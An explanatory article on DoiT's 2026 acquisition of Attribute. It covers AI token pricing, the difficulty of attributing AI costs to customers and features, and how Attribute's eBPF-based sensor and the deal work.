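# DoiT's purchase of Attribute and its product for tracing AI token costs

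## How companies pay for AI, and why the bill does not say who spent the money

Attribute is a software product that traces a company's spending on artificial intelligence (AI) back to the customer, team, feature or program that caused it. DoiT, a company that helps businesses manage their cloud bills, launched it in July 2026 after buying the startup of the same name. Finance teams call this tracing cost attribution. Companies have long done it for cloud computing, but AI has made it harder because of both what providers charge for and how software companies send them work.

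A business can pay for AI in two ways. It can send requests to a provider such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which runs the model on its own machines and charges for the text it receives and generates. Or it can run a model itself on rented machines, mainly graphics processors (GPUs), and pay for them by the hour.

### Paying by the token

Providers measure text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* equates 100 tokens to about 75 English words. The count also depends on the model. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, newer Claude models split the same text into about 30% more tokens than older ones, so two models with the same price per token can produce quite different bills.

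The price depends on four kinds of token. Input tokens are everything the customer sends, including instructions, documents and the question. Output tokens are what the model generates. Cached tokens are input that the provider has processed recently and can reuse at a discount, such as a long set of instructions that opens every request. Reasoning tokens are what the model generates while working towards its answer. The customer often doesn't see them but pays for them as output.

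The cost of a request is then a sum over the kinds of token:

cost of a request = sum of (number of tokens of each kind × price per token of that kind)

OpenAI gives the same formula on its rate card for business customers, but with three terms instead of four because it counts reasoning as output. The following example works through one request, using illustrative prices that match Anthropic's list prices for its Claude Sonnet 4.6 model.

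| Kind of token | Number | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh input | 2,000 | $3.00 | $0.0060 |
| Cached input | 8,000 | $0.30 | $0.0024 |
| Output the user sees | 400 | $15.00 | $0.0060 |
| Output spent on reasoning | 600 | $15.00 | $0.0090 |
| Total | 11,000 | | $0.0234 |

Charging all 10,000 input tokens at full price, plus the 1,000 output tokens, would give $0.045, almost double the true cost. Counting only the visible answer as output, without the reasoning, would give $0.0144 and miss more than a third of the cost. Any tool for tracing AI spending has to identify each kind of token correctly before it can usefully attribute the cost to anyone.

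The gap between fresh and cached prices has widened on newer models. Cached text costs a tenth of the fresh input price on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a twentieth on Claude Opus 5.5 and, Anthropic reports, a fortieth on Claude Fable 5.2. For GPT-6.1 Sol, OpenAI charges $2.00 per million fresh input tokens, $0.10 per million cached input tokens and $10.00 per million output tokens. At those rates the request above costs $0.0148, compared with $0.030 if all its input were priced as fresh.

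Storing text in the cache also costs money. Anthropic charges 25% more than the normal input price to write text into a cache that lasts five minutes, and twice the normal price for one that lasts an hour. If the 8,000 cached tokens in the example were not yet in the five-minute cache, writing them there would cost $0.030 and bring the request's total to $0.051, more than twice the cost of each request that follows. Google also charges for storage time, which isn't tied to any single request. On its Gemini 3.8 Flash model, reading cached text costs a tenth of the input price, and storing it costs $0.50 per million tokens per hour, a rate that doubles in January 2027.

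Reasoning tokens pose a different problem, because nobody can estimate their number from the answer. A sample usage record in OpenAI's *Reasoning models* has 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 were used for reasoning, leaving 162 for the visible answer. The guide gives a usual range of a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. It also warns that a request can hit its output limit while the model is still reasoning, in which case the customer pays but receives no visible answer. Google's output price likewise includes what it calls thinking tokens. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers, describes the same rule in *Reasoning Tokens*.

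Two requests with the same number of tokens can cost different amounts, because token prices vary and some features cost extra. OpenAI charges $10 per thousand web searches and, for most uses, doubles the input price on requests longer than 272,000 tokens. Anthropic adds 10% when a customer requires processing to stay in the United States, and takes half off for work that it can do later in bulk.

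The providers also count input tokens differently. In OpenAI's *Costs*, the reference page for its cost records, the input total includes cached tokens. Anthropic lists cached tokens separately and tells customers to add the fields together to get the full amount. The request in the worked example would show 10,000 input tokens under OpenAI's convention and 2,000 under Anthropic's, with 8,000 cached tokens also listed in both cases. A program that added the fields in OpenAI's records, as Anthropic's convention requires, would count 18,000 input tokens instead of 10,000.

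### Paying by the hour

The cost of rented GPUs is simpler to calculate because it is the number of hours multiplied by the hourly rate. At an illustrative $4 an hour, a GPU costs $96 a day whether it processes a billion tokens or sits idle. The bill lists machines and hours but not tokens. A GPU can also serve several customers at once, so the cost of one request depends on who else was using the chip, and no price list specifies how to divide the GPU's cost among them.

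### One invoice, two customers

Suppose a software company sells two AI features, a document summariser and a support agent. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, calling models and other tools and sometimes starting further agents. The company has two customers, North and South, who each use both features. Every request goes through a gateway, a service that forwards requests from the company's programs to the model provider under one shared account. Engineers like gateways because they let the company store passwords, set limits and switch providers in one place.

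Suppose the company sends 100,000 requests in a month, each with the same token counts as the example above. A detailed invoice would list 200 million fresh input tokens for $600, 800 million cached tokens for $240 and 100 million output tokens for $1,500, for a total of $2,340. The company can use this invoice to see which model it used, how well caching is working and whether spending has risen since last month.

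It cannot learn how the $2,340 divides among its customers and features. Here is one division that fits the invoice exactly:

| | Summary feature | Support agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | $585 | $117 | $702 |
| South | $234 | $1,404 | $1,638 |
| Total | $819 | $1,521 | $2,340 |

Many other divisions would produce the same bill, including the reverse, with North as the heavy user. Suppose each customer pays the company a flat $1,500 a month. If the company splits the AI bill evenly, it assigns $1,170 to each customer and believes it earns $330 from each. Under the division in the table, it earns $798 from North and loses $138 on South.

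Real invoices can be less detailed than this one. Since 1 April 2026, OpenAI has left detailed API costs off its invoices to Enterprise customers, who must now download those details separately, according to OpenAI's *Exporting monthly usage details from the API Usage Dashboard*. (An API is the interface through which one program calls another.) A company that buys Anthropic's own Claude service through Amazon's cloud, AWS, gets a single line on its AWS bill, measured in "Claude Consumption Units" worth one cent each. The month above would appear there as 234,000 units, and the company could find the breakdown only in Anthropic's console.

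AI providers' cost and usage records are more detailed than vendors of cost tools tend to suggest. OpenAI lets a customer group costs by project, user, line item and API key (the secret code by which a program identifies itself to the provider). Anthropic's *Usage and Cost API* breaks token use down by workspace, key and model, among other things, and a newer version of the service also gives costs by key. Katherine Broner and Alex Meyer work for Datadog, which sells monitoring software, including a rival tool for AI costs. They write in *Attribute AI costs across providers with Datadog Cloud Cost Management* that billing data typically stops at the model, project or workspace, with no users or API keys in the bill, which may be a fair description of the bill itself.

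Some AI charges do come with labels that identify the user. Datadog's *AI Costs* lists the labels each provider supplies, which include an employee's email address for the coding assistant Cursor, for Anthropic's Enterprise plan and, with the right set-up, for GitHub Copilot. For Google's Gemini, it lists only the model and the project. Amazon Bedrock, which resells several firms' models, can identify the user or role behind a request if the customer has turned that on in its billing report.

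None of this helps much with North and South. A "user" in these records is someone with a login at the software company, or a program acting for the company. North has no account with the provider, so the provider's records have no field for it. The gateway also forwards every request under one key, so the breakdown by key shows only one total. The company could separate the costs by giving each customer and feature its own key, or by having the gateway log who asked for what.

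### Why the company wants the answer

The obvious reason to trace costs is pricing. If South's support conversations cost the company more than South pays, the company can raise the fee, charge by the conversation or move the agent to a cheaper model, but only if it knows about the loss. *Why We're Launching Attribute™*, by DoiT's Vadim Solovey (2026), lists the questions that boards and finance chiefs now ask their engineers: what each customer costs to serve, which AI features reduce the profit margin, and which agents spend money "with nothing to show for it". Solovey is selling a product that answers these questions, but the arithmetic above also shows why the first two matter. The company has the same problem with internal budgets, because the summary and support teams can hardly keep to separate limits if the bill combines their spending.

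Agents make the problem more urgent because their costs can climb quickly. A model does not retain earlier steps by itself, so an agent commonly resends the whole conversation each time. In a support case with 20 steps, each adding 1,000 tokens, the agent sends 1,000 tokens, then 2,000, and so on up to 20,000. That totals 210,000 input tokens for a conversation only 20,000 tokens long, or $0.63 at $3 per million, before any output. Because 190,000 of those tokens are repeats, caching cuts the cost to about $0.13 at Anthropic's prices for reading and writing the cache. But if a fault keeps the agent going for 40 steps, the input rises to 820,000 tokens, nearly four times as many for twice as many steps.

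An agent that starts other agents multiplies the charges further. Solovey gives the example of an agent that starts a thousand sub-agents overnight, running up charges before the engineers have adapted their tracking code. The company would soon notice the jump in its total, since Anthropic's records usually update within about five minutes. But it could not tell from the total which agent to stop or whose request had started it.

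The people who deal with such questions mostly work in FinOps, the practice of managing cloud and AI spending jointly between finance and engineering. The FinOps Foundation, the field's trade body, defines it more broadly in *What is FinOps?*, in terms of maximising "the business value of technology". AI spending is now a routine part of the job, and 98% of respondents to the Linux Foundation's *State of FinOps Survey* (2026) managed it.

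Their usual tool is the tag, a label attached to a cloud resource or a request so that its cost can be grouped later. A database might carry the tag "support team". The FinOps Foundation says allocation, its word for apportioning costs to those responsible, relies on account structures, tags, labels and information derived from them. It also notes that companies cannot apply tags retroactively. If the company first grows suspicious about South in March, it cannot label February's requests.

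When a tag on a machine is too coarse, engineers add instrumentation, which is code or labels that make a program report what it does. In the example, they might change the support agent so that every call to the model carries the customer's name. Someone has to repeat this work for each new feature and maintain it. Solovey grants that tagging and instrumentation can get a company to "good enough" on ordinary cloud bills, where the shared infrastructure changes slowly and its owners are fairly clear, but DoiT objects to relying on them for AI.

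## The deal: what DoiT bought and what it launched in July 2026

DoiT, based in Santa Clara, California, resells cloud services, sells software for controlling their cost and lends customers its own engineers. It had sold conventional cloud cost tools for years before its chief executive, Vadim Solovey, argued that such tools fall short on AI. Attribute, the startup it bought, was much smaller and measured use differently.

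### How DoiT earns its money

DoiT manages more than $20 billion in cloud spending for 4,500 customers in 27 countries, according to the product's press release, *DoiT Launches Attribute™* (Heinemann, 2026). This is money that customers spend on cloud services, not DoiT's revenue. It may not be a yearly figure, since Heinemann writes that DoiT "manages" the sum, while Solovey writes that it "has managed" it. Divided equally, $20 billion comes to about $4.4 million per customer, which is a large cloud bill for one year but a modest one over the fifteen years that Solovey says DoiT has been doing this work.

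Part of DoiT's income comes from reselling. Customers can buy Amazon's AWS, Google Cloud or Microsoft's Azure through DoiT at partner prices and get one invoice for all three, according to DoiT's *A better way to buy cloud*. Resellers generally earn a margin, incentive payments from the cloud provider, or both, and these tend to grow with sales. In 2023 DoiT signed a five-year agreement with AWS to drive $5 billion in business, according to *Cloud Star DoiT On Buying Startups, AI ‘Tokenomics’ Shift*, an interview in CRN, a trade publication for technology resellers. A DoiT release about its chief operating officer describes the same target as $5 billion "in sales". On a page apparently written for AWS's own sales staff, DoiT offers its consulting "at no incremental cost to your customer" and promises to help customers "consume the best that AWS has to offer".

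DoiT also charges for its software, Cloud Intelligence. Under the terms in DoiT's *Cloud Intelligence billing*, customers on the two higher tiers pay the greater of a minimum fee or a percentage of their monthly cloud spending. Each contract sets the percentage. DoiT applies it to the customer's spending, after discounts, across every connected cloud account, including services bought elsewhere.

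If the percentage is 2% and the customer spends $1 million a month, DoiT's monthly fee is $20,000. If DoiT then saved the customer the 21% it advertises, its own fee would fall to $15,800, unless the contract's minimum was higher.

DoiT has an interest in how much its customers spend, both as a reseller and as a software vendor. Many of its competitors have less of a stake as resellers. *DoiT mirrors Pump's bundled model*, a short analysis by the research firm Sacra, contrasts DoiT with CloudZero, Vantage and Finout, which mainly analyse spending after it has been billed and generally don't handle the billing. But DoiT also has good reason to save its customers money, because they come to it for savings, it says they are not locked in, and it gains more from keeping a customer with a smaller bill than from losing one.

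With AI, this interest depends on where the customer runs its models. DoiT's billing terms name AWS, Azure and Google Cloud as the connected clouds, so GPUs rented from AWS would count towards the fee, while a bill paid directly to OpenAI or Anthropic apparently would not. If the software company in the earlier example had been paying its $2,340 token bill directly to the provider, moving the same work to GPUs on AWS would therefore increase the spending that counts towards DoiT's fee.

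A customer might bear that in mind when DoiT advises it on where to run a model. The fee seems less likely to tempt DoiT to assign North's costs to South. Heinemann gives no price for Attribute itself, so it is unclear whether DoiT charges for it in the same way.

### Attribute before the deal

Izhak Zimmermann and Liad Tropp founded Attribute in 2023, with Zimmermann as chief executive and Tropp as chief technology officer. The company registered in Israel on 2 January 2023, according to *Attribute*, an entry in Startupim's directory of Israeli startups. The directory lists Attribute's headquarters in Tel Aviv, while CRN describes the company as based in San Francisco and Israel.

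Zimmermann previously worked in security and low-level systems. He spent nearly five years as a researcher in the Israeli military and then ran a small consultancy on computer internals and security, according to DoiT's *Izhak Zimmermann*. He has degrees in music and technology from Bar-Ilan University. According to the profile, he started Attribute because of "the cost allocation problem everyone was duct-taping with tags".

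That problem was originally about cloud bills in general. FinOps Foundation's *Attribute*, a member listing that was online in late 2025, describes a product that groups cloud costs by business measures without tags, so that companies can work out their margins and set prices. The listing doesn't mention AI. The product already included the sensor, which already used eBPF, a Linux facility for running small, checked programs inside the core of the operating system. On its company page, *Solving Cost Observability Challenges With New Technology*, Attribute promised "Tagless technology" and an account of every dollar.

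A company with North and South as customers could have used the older product to answer much the same question about servers and databases instead of tokens. DoiT therefore bought a general cost-tracing tool and launched it mainly for AI. It has kept the wider use, and Heinemann lists Kubernetes clusters (groups of machines that share the work of running many programs), databases, storage and networks among the things whose costs Attribute can divide. The change of emphasis matters to a buyer because experience with the sensor on ordinary cloud systems does not show how well it handles tokens.

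Attribute was still small when DoiT bought it. An earlier profile from the same directory, Startupim (2025), lists 34 employees in April 2025 and an investment round the month before, led by the venture firm S Capital, for an undisclosed amount. The current entry adds IBI as an investor and calls the round "seed", where the earlier profile had "pre-seed", the usual name for an earlier stage. It lists 39 employees, but that number may be unreliable because the directory also includes Solovey, DoiT's chief executive, on Attribute's team as an "engineer".

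### From the first post to the launch

Solovey made the case for the product on 1 July 2026, explaining why "we built this" without mentioning that DoiT was buying a company. CRN reported the purchase at 6:00 a.m. Eastern time on 7 July in *DoiT Buys AI FinOps Startup Attribute, Launches AI Token Cost Management Product*. DoiT's own press release followed, time-stamped 8:05.

In that release, Heinemann announced that Attribute was generally available, meaning on sale and not just in testing. He too didn't mention the purchase. The only hint of it was a quotation from Zimmermann, identified in the release as "General Manager of Attribute". DoiT had been more open about earlier deals, using the word "Acquires" in its headlines about LiveDiagrams and CloudWize.

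Attribute was more direct. In a post headed "Attribute Joins DoIt", it told existing customers that development would speed up and that the product would cover more AI providers. It also quoted a sentence by Solovey, citing "the acquisition announcement" as the source. The sentence appears in his post of 1 July, which does not announce an acquisition. Attribute's staff evidently thought of the product launch and the sale of their company as the same event.

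Neither company has published a date for signing or closing the deal. CRN's summary says that DoiT "is buying" Attribute, while its article says that DoiT "has acquired" it. "Has acquired" fits the other evidence better. By 7 July Zimmermann had a DoiT job title and DoiT was selling the product. Three days later Amit Kinha, DoiT's field chief technology officer, used the past tense when he discussed the purchase with CRN. Startupim dates the acquisition to July 2026 without giving a day. The companies may well have agreed terms earlier, since DoiT had to prepare the product for sale.

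The later news is mostly about DoiT's wider campaign on AI costs. On 4 August DoiT announced that it had become a founding member of the Tokenomics Foundation, a new body to set standards on AI token costs, and cited its experience with Attribute. On 6 September Solovey published an opinion piece in Hebrew on what a company got in return for its investment in AI, a question he says every finance chief asks. Four days later, a press release by DoiT (2026) covered another of its products, which helps AWS partners meet new requirements to prove they have delivered AI projects.

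### What DoiT may have paid

The companies did not disclose the terms, CRN reported. Estimates put the price at about $65 million and Attribute's total funding before the sale at about $13.5 million. Secondary accounts trace both estimates to a 17 August report by CTech, an Israeli business news site.

Startupim's entry adds little support to the estimates. It lists the same two numbers as facts, without a source. Startupim last updated the entry on 19 August, two days after CTech's report, so it may have copied them. The entry is also inconsistent about Attribute's only funding round, dating it to both March 2025 and August 2026 and describing the money as both seed funding and private equity.

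If both estimates are right, DoiT paid almost five times what investors had put into Attribute. We still can't tell what the founders or investors made, because the size of their stakes is not public. The price is also weak evidence of how well the product was selling, since a buyer may pay for engineers and technology as much as for revenue.

### The fifth purchase in eighteen months

Attribute was the latest in a series of DoiT acquisitions that began with two in January 2025 (DoiT, 2025). CRN gives the months of the CloudWize and SELECT purchases.

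| Company | Bought | What its product does |
|---|---|---|
| PerfectScale | January 2025 | Adjusts Kubernetes systems to reduce waste |
| LiveDiagrams | January 2025 | Maps how the parts of a cloud system connect |
| CloudWize | October 2025 | Finds security and compliance faults in cloud accounts |
| SELECT | January 2026 | Improves cost and performance on Snowflake, a data storage and analysis service |
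| Attribute | Reported July 2026 | Assigns shared cloud and AI costs to whoever caused them |

DoiT had planned to grow by acquisition since at least 2019, when the private equity firm Charlesbank and affiliated investors put more than $100 million into the company. This was its first outside investment, and the investors listed "strategic acquisitions" among the uses for the money. On 6 March 2025, according to IT Brief India, DoiT announced a $250 million programme for AI and automation. It had already bought PerfectScale and LiveDiagrams, and it described its purchase of CloudWize as part of the programme.

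Attribute seems to belong there too, though neither Heinemann in the release nor Kinha in interviews with CRN makes the connection. Its estimated price is about a quarter of the $250 million.

DoiT's earlier purchases mostly helped customers change something, such as the size of a machine or a risky setting. Solovey presented CloudWize as a way to prevent faults that later lead to waste and outages. Attribute instead identifies whose work a cost came from, and someone else, or another DoiT product, has to decide what to do about it. PerfectScale's name now covers DoiT's tools for Snowflake, Databricks and BigQuery as well as Kubernetes, so a customer could find an expensive workload with Attribute and trim it with PerfectScale. This is an obvious commercial attraction for DoiT of owning both.

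### Why DoiT did not extend its own platform

Kinha told CRN on 10 July that other vendors had responded to AI costs by connecting more data sources and building bigger dashboards, treating AI as an addition to the cloud bill. DoiT thought these changes would help but not solve the problem. He said AI spending is more volatile than cloud spending and spread more widely across a company, and that older tools were not designed to show activity within the shared GPUs, accounts and gateways that agents use.

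He wanted customers to be able to see, as spending happened, whether a person or an agent had triggered it and which individual and project it belonged to. DoiT concluded that this needed a separate technology, "not just an iterative extension of our cloud cost platform". Attribute had already built one, and DoiT "moved quickly" to buy the company.

This explains why DoiT wanted a different method better than why it bought one instead of building it. Any company can write eBPF programs, and DoiT employs plenty of engineers. DoiT most likely bought Attribute to save time. Zimmermann and Tropp had been working on the problem since 2023, and DoiT wanted a product while companies were still choosing how to track their AI costs. Solovey wrote in his launch post that the time to choose was "now, not after the next surprise bill".

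DoiT may already have been able to divide many cloud bills but wanted a better way to divide the shared ones, especially for AI. Its sales page already offers "flexible allocation and reporting" of cloud costs, and Attribute, in its post on joining DoiT, credited DoiT's platform with allocating costs on Kubernetes. Attribute somewhat oversimplified when it wrote in the same post that DoiT could show customers what they were spending but had no way to tell them whose workloads were responsible.

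Kinha also gave commercial reasons for the purchase. He expects Attribute to make DoiT more useful to its existing large and mid-sized customers and to give other companies a reason to switch to DoiT. He also expects engineers to use the product more than finance teams do, because engineers know what a piece of work was for and can judge whether it was worth the money. That would give DoiT a second group of users at each customer.

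The purchase also suits DoiT's relationship with AWS. DoiT helped AWS test a new credential for partners who can show that a customer's investment produced a measurable result, and was among the first companies to receive it. Kinha told CRN that AWS created the credential to help customers find partners who can tell whether AI spending paid off. If the sensor can record how much each project spent, that record would help DoiT with the cost side of that question.

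## DoiT's case: measure use inside the operating system

DoiT argues that a company should record AI use on the machines where it happens, instead of relying on engineers to label it. Labels work only if someone thinks of them in advance. An SDK (here, ready-made code that engineers wrap around each call to a model) "only sees the calls someone remembered to wrap", Heinemann writes. If the software company's engineers wrap the summary feature but forget the support agent, they can explain $819 of the $2,340 bill but not the other $1,521, which most needed explaining.

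### Why better labelling might not be enough

Solovey argues that labelling would fail even if engineers never forgot to tag anything, because of how AI systems work. A tag describes a resource, so it is useful as long as the resource has one owner. A GPU that runs models for several products has no single owner, so a tag naming any one team is wrong part of the time, and engineers can't wrap an SDK around a chip. Gateways create a similar problem because all requests leave them under one key, and Solovey writes that no tag "survives the hop".

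Agents also change faster than engineers can label their calls. Engineers can label a new feature's calls when they release it, but they can't label the calls of a thousand sub-agents that an agent starts overnight, as in Solovey's example. These sub-agents may also add costs outside the AI bill, such as database charges, which nothing links to the requests that caused them.

Some existing tools rely on engineers to write rules for dividing costs, and others infer missing tags from other data. Solovey accepts that both improve on manual tagging, but objects that they work backwards from labels and cannot reliably recover a label that nobody attached.

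Attribute also has practical objections to gateway logs. Companies may keep only a sample of their logs, or delete them after a while, so the logged usage doesn't add up to the bill. A gateway may also combine several callers' work into one request to the provider, and a single tag can't divide the cost of that request among them.

The argument is more convincing for GPUs than for gateways. A company that runs its own gateway can record each caller where the streams merge, so tags don't need to be preserved beyond that point. But someone still has to make every program identify itself and its customer, and maintain this as the programs change, which is the work DoiT proposes to remove.

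### eBPF and the kernel's safety check

A program normally has to make a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system, to send data over the network. Software that observes these requests can record which program contacted which service, even if the program's developers did not plan for it.

Attribute's sensor does this with eBPF (extended Berkeley Packet Filter), a technology first used to filter network packets. Engineers now use it to attach small programs to many kinds of kernel event. *What is an eBPF sensor?* (Palmer, 2026), a guide on DoiT's site, compares it with two older methods. A kernel module can observe just as much, but it has unrestricted access to the kernel's memory, so one bug can crash the machine. Monitoring from inside an application is safer but can record only what that application exposes.

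eBPF reduces the danger of working in the kernel by checking each program before it runs. A part of the kernel called the verifier examines the code and rejects it if it might never finish or might read memory that it shouldn't. Unkey's *What eBPF is* gives a similar account from outside DoiT. Unkey uses eBPF to count network traffic, and it explains that the kernel also limits how many instructions the program can execute. The worst that a bug in its own program could do, Unkey writes, is make the verifier reject the next version or make the counters read too low.

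A counter that reads too low doesn't harm the machine, but it could be a serious problem in a cost tool. The verifier checks only that a sensor is safe to run, so it would pass one that missed a tenth of South's requests. A customer can therefore judge Attribute's accuracy only by comparing its totals with the bills.

Datadog's experience supports the first step of DoiT's method. The company needed to know which container (a package holding a program and the files it needs) owned each network connection. It used to check the system at intervals, which slowed things down and lost data. According to a case study by the eBPF Foundation, eBPF solved both problems. Linking the container to a customer, and the customer to a sum of money, takes further steps.

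### One request from South

Suppose a user at South asks the support agent a question. The agent runs in a container on one of the software company's machines. It sends the model a request with the same token counts as before, and the gateway forwards this under the shared key. DoiT's *Data Flow* describes the stages through which Attribute would process it:

1. The sensor on the agent's machine observes the network traffic and connects it to the process and container responsible. Another sensor runs beside the gateway. There, DoiT explains, it observes both the call into the gateway, where the caller's identity is intact, and the call out to the provider, where the token use appears.
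2. The sensor checks which protocol the traffic uses. It parses only the protocols that the customer has agreed to and ignores everything else.
3. From the traffic it parses, the sensor extracts the fields it needs for cost. Here these would include the model, the token counts, the program that made the call and something that identifies South.
4. The sensor puts these fields into a structured record, which DoiT calls an event, and sends it to Attribute's servers on Google Cloud. It does not send the original packets.
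5. The servers combine the events with billing data and with the cloud providers' own measurements of how heavily the company used its resources.
6. They assign the cost to a workload (a program or service doing a particular job), and to the feature, customer or agent behind it.

If Attribute correctly assigns all 60,000 of South's support requests that month, it reaches the $1,404 that the invoice could not show.

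DoiT publishes part of the code that builds a sample event. The event contains the address contacted, the type and path of the request, the number of requests and the total time they took, grouped by workload. Since it includes a request count, one event can evidently summarise many requests. Such summaries would be enough to divide the bill between North and South if the sensor kept their totals separate, but they would be less helpful for explaining why a single conversation was expensive. However, Heinemann promises costs per request and per session, and DoiT may use more detailed events for model calls than the one in its sample.

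The second stage also needs some preparation, because the sensor ignores traffic in any protocol that the company and DoiT leave off the agreed list, however much that traffic costs.

Gateways that another company operates are a harder case. DoiT's *Trace Every AI Token to the Customer, Feature, and Agent Behind It* says Attribute works with these "managed" gateways too. The software company presumably can't install a sensor on them, so Attribute would have data only from the first hop. It would need to get the token counts from the gateway's reply or from billing data.

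### How the sensor finds the customer

The kernel tracks processes but not customers. North and South use the same support agent, possibly in the same container, so the process identifies the feature but not which customer was using it. To identify the customer, Attribute uses deep packet inspection, which reads the contents of network messages as well as their addresses.

DoiT's *Cost and margin per customer. Even for AI* names three identifiers that the sensor looks for: a client ID, which is a code that an application assigns to each customer; an HTTP header, which is a labelled field sent ahead of a web message; and a JSON Web Token (JWT), which is a signed piece of text that a program presents to show whom it is acting for. JWTs are unrelated to the tokens that AI providers charge for. An illustration in Attribute's *Know the True Cost of Every Customer* links a user name, a client ID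 and a network address to one customer, Acme, and adds up Acme's AI, database and network costs.

Tracing costs with the customer identifiers already in an application is probably the best idea in the product. Applications need these identifiers to work, so they are likely to be more complete than cost labels, which only the finance team uses. If an engineer forgets a cost label, the application works as before and nobody notices until the end of the month. If the customer identifier is missing, the application breaks or shows one customer's documents to another.

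They are still labels that somebody wrote, though, and the sensor has to connect them to the right model call. The header that identifies South arrives with the user's question, but the agent's later call to the gateway may contain only a prompt, so Attribute must match the two messages. This is fairly easy if the agent serves one user at a time and much harder if it serves hundreds at once. DoiT describes this step only as correlating identifiers with the resources consumed. A comparable open-source tool needed special support for one way that Python programs handle many tasks at once, which suggests that observing the kernel is not enough by itself.

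DoiT is also inconsistent about JWTs. It lists them among the identifiers that the sensor reads, but when describing the data flow, it says the sensor doesn't parse authentication tokens, which JWTs usually are. The sensor might read the customer's ID and discard the rest of the token. Buyers who can identify their customers only by JWT should ask DoiT how the sensor handles them.

### Fifteen minutes to install

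Heinemann and Solovey both say installation takes about 15 minutes, but the actual time depends on where the company runs its programs. DoiT's *Attribute AWS integration* covers Kubernetes clusters on AWS, and separate guides cover Amazon's other ways of running programs.

| Where the programs run | What the customer does | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes on AWS | Runs a set-up script on the paying account and each sub-account, then installs the sensor on every cluster | Encrypted Java traffic needs an added component |
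| Individual AWS machines (EC2) | Runs an installer on each machine, or builds it into the image from which new machines start | Someone types in the workload's name |
| Amazon's container service (ECS) | Creates one set of resources per region and one service per cluster | The standard template leaves out machines with ARM processors |
| Fargate, where Amazon manages the machines | Edits each program's definition and start command | DoiT recommends adding a virtual processor |

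Fifteen minutes seems a fair estimate for one cluster. A company with a paying account, three sub-accounts and eight clusters would have twelve steps, which would take three hours at 15 minutes each, plus the time to get permission. That is still far less work than wrapping every call to a model.

The claim that Attribute needs no labels or instrumentation has clearer exceptions. For individual machines, DoiT's *Attribute EC2 Sensor Installation* tells the person installing the sensor to enter the workload's name by hand. If the company later used the machine for something else, it would presumably have to correct the name. On Fargate, the sensor runs inside the customer's container, and DoiT's *Attribute Sensor for AWS Fargate* tells engineers to change how the program starts. They don't have to rewrite the program, but Zimmermann's claim in the launch release that there is "nothing to instrument"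 isn't quite right.

Java programs need the most attention because they encrypt their traffic in a way that the sensor cannot read from outside. DoiT therefore adds a small component inside the program, as its *Attribute Java Instrumentation Guide* explains. The AWS guide's default settings use a version of this component that covers only programs the customer has labeled with an annotation and then restarted.

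A company whose support agent is written in Java would therefore start by adding a tag, called an annotation, even though the product is sold as tagless. One annotation can cover a whole group of programs, so the work is small. But if the company forgets it, the agent runs normally and its encrypted calls go unrecorded, much as they would if an engineer forgot the SDK. DoiT also offers an automatic version that needs no annotations, but it misses any connection the program opened before the component was in place.

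The sensor uses some of the customer's computing power too. DoiT's *Overview*, which introduces the product's help pages, claims "no performance overhead". Elsewhere DoiT reports that the sensor stayed within a cap of 5% of processor use in its tests, even at peak load. The second claim is more believable, and the overhead it describes is small.

### The same day, the first week or the first 90 days

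DoiT has given different estimates of how soon results arrive. Solovey promised token economics "by end of day" in his post of 1 July, and Heinemann promised costs per customer, feature and agent on the day of installation. In a separate announcement, *Introducing Attribute™*, Solovey wrote that costs per customer, feature and team typically arrive "within the first week".

DoiT's *Attribute Service Description* describes a much longer process. In a typical first 90 days, DoiT's engineers check that the customer's systems are compatible, help install the sensor and agree with the customer on how to define its teams, features and tenants (the customers who share a system). They then compare the costs Attribute assigned with the cloud bills, measure how much spending remains unassigned, and adjust the model.

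These timetables may describe different stages of the same work. The sensor can report use soon after it starts, so the software company might well learn on the first day that the support agent makes more calls than the summary feature. Checking whether the figures match its bills would take longer. The company would want to rule out a measurement error before raising South's fee because of a $138 loss.

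A high overall success rate wouldn't settle this. Suppose North's 5,000 support requests ran on ARM machines that the standard ECS template had left out. Attribute would record 95,000 of the month's 100,000 requests and assign $2,223 of the $2,340, or 95%, but it would miss all of North's support costs and understate North's total by a sixth. If the company then divided the missing $117 in proportion to the recorded costs, it would charge South about $86 for North's requests.

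DoiT's promise to measure unassigned spending is therefore more useful to a customer than the claim of "100% AI allocated" on its product page. In its service description, DoiT also commits to showing gaps in coverage. DoiT's *Attribute Sensor for AWS ECS* does warn customers about the ARM machines, so a careful installer would avoid this gap.

The same description qualifies Heinemann's promise of figures that take "no engineering effort to produce or maintain". DoiT has removed much of the labelling from the code, but some remains in the set-up. Customers must maintain the sensor and work with DoiT to keep the definitions up to date as their teams, models and tenants change. Attribute may detect a new agent automatically, but someone still has to decide which product's budget it belongs to.

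### Which providers and clouds it covers

The launch release names Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Gemini and Amazon Bedrock as sources of AI costs. The product's help overview lists token attribution only for OpenAI and sensor installation only on AWS services. Taken alone, this would suggest that DoiT announced more than it had built.

An outdated help page is the likelier explanation, given DoiT's other documents. OpenAI was the first AI provider whose costs Attribute could break down, so an early list would have named no other AI provider. DoiT's *Anthropic Integration* explains how to connect Anthropic's billing data, for companies that pay by use and those that pay per employee seat. DoiT also has deployment guides for Google Cloud and Azure, and its product page lists Google's Vertex AI and OpenAI's models on Azure as supported services.

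But a billing connection does not prove that the sensor can identify each kind of token in a provider's traffic. In an older description of its OpenAI feature, Attribute promised only to separate prompts (input) from completions (output). That split would miss the discount on cached text, nearly doubling the apparent cost of the example request. Heinemann says the product now separates cached and reasoning tokens automatically, and the product page also mentions cached tokens. A buyer could test this by sending a few requests of known size to each provider it uses.

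### What "real time" means

Kinha told CRN that customers would get spending information in real time, fast enough to act "before the next bill arrives". The sensor can observe use as it happens, but the cost depends partly on billing data, which the providers release on their own schedule.

On AWS, Attribute reads Amazon's standard cost export, according to the integration guide. DoiT says Amazon updates that export at least once a day. AWS costs typically take 24 to 72 hours to appear in DoiT's main console. Attribute is a separate product and may process the export faster, but it can't use a charge that Amazon hasn't yet reported. For Anthropic, DoiT's instructions include a request for daily costs to test the billing connection. According to Frontegg, which documents a connector to both Anthropic's cost and usage reports, the cost report gives only daily totals, while the usage report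 can go down to the minute.

Attribute could show a cost sooner by multiplying the tokens it observes by the provider's list prices. This would be an estimate, because the bill may include negotiated discounts or other charges that don't appear in the traffic. The estimate would often be good enough. If South's support agent got stuck in a loop, an engineer could use the sensor's records to find and stop it without waiting for the exact cost.

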